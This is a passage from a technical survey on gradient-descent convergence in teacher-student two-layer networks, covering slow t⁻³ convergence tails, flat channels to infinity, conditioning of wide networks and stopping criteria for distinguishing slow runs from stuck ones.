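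The cube in the formula comes from the ReLU's kink. With a smooth activation, moving two units apart by ε changes their combined output by about ε² across many inputs, so the loss is proportional to ε⁴. Gradient flow then gives a loss proportional to t⁻². Xu and Du cite simulations of error-function networks that agree with this rate.

The theorem does not cover larger teachers, but the local calculation should still apply. The other student units can adjust to the ridge, but it is too thin for them to cancel, and their adjustments change the loss only at order ε⁴. The last stretch of training is therefore likely to slow in the same way at K = M + 1 whenever two student units end up sharing a teacher vector.

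### Recovery from a low starting loss

Training can still reach a perfect solution with a weak gradient if the loss starts low. Zhou, Ge and Jin proved this for a teacher that outputs Σⱼ |vⱼ·x| and a student that outputs Σᵢ |wᵢ||wᵢ·x|. They used absolute values because a ReLU student can have zero loss even if some of its units match no teacher vector, as in the polygon example.

They showed that when the loss L is below a certain threshold, the gradient has length at least κL, where κ is of order 1/√M for teacher vectors of length 1. The student therefore cannot get stuck at any positive loss below this threshold. Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so the loss falls at least as fast as a constant times M/t. Neither the threshold nor this bound depends on K. For a one-unit ReLU teacher, Xu and Du strengthened the gradient bound from a multiple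 of L to a multiple of L^(2/3), which gives the t⁻³ rate.

The starting condition is hard to meet. The threshold is polynomial in 1/M and in the smallest angle between teacher vectors, so it is low for teachers with many or similar units. Zhou and colleagues reached it by choosing random directions for the student units and fitting their lengths by least squares, but they needed a number of units that grows exponentially with the input dimension. If they first estimate the space spanned by the teacher vectors, the number grows exponentially with M instead.

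*How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (Zhou and Ge, 2024) extends local recovery to ReLU networks with trained readout weights of either sign. In these networks, two student units can nearly cancel each other without matching anything in the teacher. To prevent this, the method adds weight decay, a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. It also removes the constant and linear parts of the teacher's output before training and gives the student its own constant and linear terms.

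The student must start with a penalised loss within order λ^(9/5) of the lowest penalised loss possible at any width. Training then proceeds in stages, halving λ at each one, and K ≥ M is wide enough for this part. The complete algorithm needs many more units because it first has to place at least one near every teacher vector.

The number of stages needed to reach a loss of ε grows only as log(1/ε), but the total number of steps is polynomial in 1/ε because the largest step size the theorem allows is proportional to λ¹². Each halving of λ reduces that step size by a factor of 4,096.

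### Why wider networks can also look faster

Sareen and colleagues found the opposite trend. They trained students with 8, 16, 32 and 64 units to match a teacher with M = 8. The wider students converged in fewer steps, and their minima were better conditioned, meaning that the largest and smallest positive curvatures were closer together. Gradient descent works better near such minima because one step size suits every curved direction.

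Their explanation uses unit splitting with trained readout weights. Replacing a unit with m copies that share its readout weight equally multiplies the curvature for the readout weight by m and divides the curvature for each incoming weight by m. Suppose the curvature is 1 for the readout weight and 16 for an incoming weight, and the two weights do not interact. Splitting the unit into four makes both curvatures equal to 4.

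This shows that wide networks have well-conditioned minima, but not that training finds them. For ReLU units, the extra width isn't necessary in this example, because doubling the incoming vector and halving the readout weight makes both curvatures equal to 4 without changing the unit's output.

Both sets of findings can hold because the conditioning measure leaves out directions with zero curvature. In the two-unit example, changes to the sum w₁ + w₂ have a curvature of 1, and changes that leave the sum fixed have a curvature of 0. All the positive curvatures are equal, so the conditioning is perfect, but the slow t⁻³ approach takes place entirely in the zero-curvature directions.

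Extra width speeds up training in the other directions. When K student units share one teacher vector, the curvature for their sum is K/2, so the student corrects its total output faster as K grows. Similarly, in Xu and Du's second phase, each step multiplies the missing length by about 1 − Kη/2, where η is the step size. Wider students still take longer to align their individual units.

Sareen and colleagues ended a run once its loss fell below 5 × 10⁻⁵. In the two-unit example, the loss takes about 20 units of time to fall from 0.001 to that threshold, but 1.2 million to reach 10⁻¹⁸. Their experiments therefore mostly left out the slow tail and measured the part of training that width can speed up.

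### Flat channels to infinity

A run can also slow down at a positive loss without approaching any finite minimum. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) describe long channels along which the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly, as the readout weights of two units grow towards plus and minus infinity and their incoming vectors become equal.

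The two large outputs nearly cancel, and their difference remains useful. Let the incoming vectors be w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ has length 1, and let the difference between the readout weights be a/ε. As ε shrinks, the combined output of the two units approaches

c φ(w·x) + a (Δ·x) φ′(w·x),

where c is the sum of the readout weights and φ is the activation. The second term is a derivative of the original unit, which no single unit can produce. A channel can therefore lead to a good solution. In one example with two error-function units, the best solution lies at the infinite end of a channel.

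Near the end of a channel, the loss exceeds its limiting value by an amount proportional to ε², and its slope along the channel is proportional to ε³. Under gradient flow, the readout weights then grow only as t^(1/4), so reaching twice the size takes 16 times as long. Ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η gets stuck when ε is of order √η, because the curvature across the channel grows as 1/ε² and descent becomes unstable once the curvature exceeds 2/η. The point where it stops looks like a flat minimum with finite weights.

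To measure how common channels are, Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks from random starts, mostly with one hidden layer of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units. They counted a run as being in a channel if it met three conditions:

- The norm of its parameters exceeded 1,000.
- The cosine distance between two incoming vectors was below 0.001.
- More than 90% of the weight updates lay within the channel's directions.

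The paper reports a substantial probability of reaching a channel on every dataset, and a higher probability for rougher target functions. It plots the frequency for each architecture but gives no percentages by width. Because the targets were not teacher networks of known width, these frequencies could not show the effect of exceeding M.

In a separate experiment with one to five hidden units and no biases, between 10% and 30% of runs ended at flat local minima where two units had the same incoming vector, the kind that Fukumizu and Amari's splitting theorem predicts. These minima are not channels, and they almost disappeared when the units had biases.

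Channels require readout weights of opposite signs, so they cannot explain stuck runs in studies that fix these weights at 1. They could affect studies that train the readout weights. A run in a channel at positive loss has failed to copy the teacher, but it is not evidence of a finite spurious minimum.

### Telling slow runs from stuck ones

Each common stopping test can misclassify some runs.

| Test | Possible mistake |
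|---|---|
| Very low loss threshold | Counts a slow success as a failure |
| High loss threshold | Counts a bad minimum with low loss as a success |
| Small gradient | Counts a saddle or channel as a local minimum |
| Time limit | Counts an unfinished run as stuck |
| Positive curvature in every direction | Rejects flat minima, including perfect solutions |

Wide students can take longer to reach a low loss threshold, because their loss may fall as t⁻³ while the loss of a student as wide as the teacher falls exponentially. If both have the same time limit, extra width can look less helpful than it is. In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) used a threshold of 10⁻²⁰ for a four-unit teacher. They added one random unit to starting weights from which four-unit students had succeeded, and only about 65% of the new runs succeeded. If any of the other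 runs were still descending slowly, the true rate is higher. In the two-unit ReLU example, gradient flow would need about 5.5 million units of time to reach 10⁻²⁰.

A finite dataset can shorten the slow tail for ReLU students. Once no training data point lies between the hyperplanes where the two units switch on, the pair acts like a single unit on the data. In the two-unit example with 10,000 data points, this happens at a loss of roughly 2 × 10⁻¹³, and the error then falls exponentially.

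A high threshold works only if it is below the loss at every bad minimum. Safran and Shamir's threshold of 0.001 was safe for the teachers they tested, but it would not be for a much larger one. The loss with one anti-aligned unit is about 0.297/M, which falls below 0.001 when M exceeds roughly 300.

**Gradients and time limits.** A small gradient at positive loss shows only that training is slow. In a channel, the slope can fall to around 10⁻⁹ once the readout weights reach the thousands, even though the loss is still decreasing. Extending the run helps, but the loss may change too little to notice. Reducing the step size is a better test for a channel, because a smaller step lets the readout weights grow further. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues also alternated between halving ε and resuming gradient flow, which moves a run along a channel much faster than training alone.

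The slow approach to a perfect solution probably does not explain why some runs in Huang and colleagues' counts had not settled at K = M + 1. Those runs had losses above 0.001, and in the two-unit example the loss falls below that within about 12 units of time. Saddles at higher loss are a more likely cause.

At equal width, Safran and colleagues trained until the gradient's length was at most 10⁻¹² and then checked that every curvature was positive. The same check fails for wider students because a perfect solution with two units on one teacher vector has directions of zero curvature, which rounding errors can make look slightly positive or negative. Safran and Shamir's certificate has the same limitation, since it can prove that a strict minimum exists but not a flat one, such as those of the three-unit teacher at K ≥ 4.

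A sound protocol therefore reports how many runs succeed, how many reach a confirmed local minimum and how many remain unsettled. It also reports the step size and time limit at every width, and the full distribution of final losses, so that readers can see whether the threshold falls in a gap. For runs with positive loss, it adds the gradient, the lowest curvatures, the largest readout weights and the smallest angle between student units. These measurements help distinguish a strict minimum from a flat one, a saddle or a channel.

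Switching to a method that uses curvature at the end of each run can quickly finish many of the runs that are slowly approaching zero loss. In the two-unit example, each step of Newton's method in the direction of u halves ε and divides the loss by eight. About 17 such steps reduce the loss from 0.001 to 10⁻¹⁸, while gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 would take 12 million. Newton's method can also converge to saddles, so it is still necessary to check the curvature wherever a run finishes at a positive loss.
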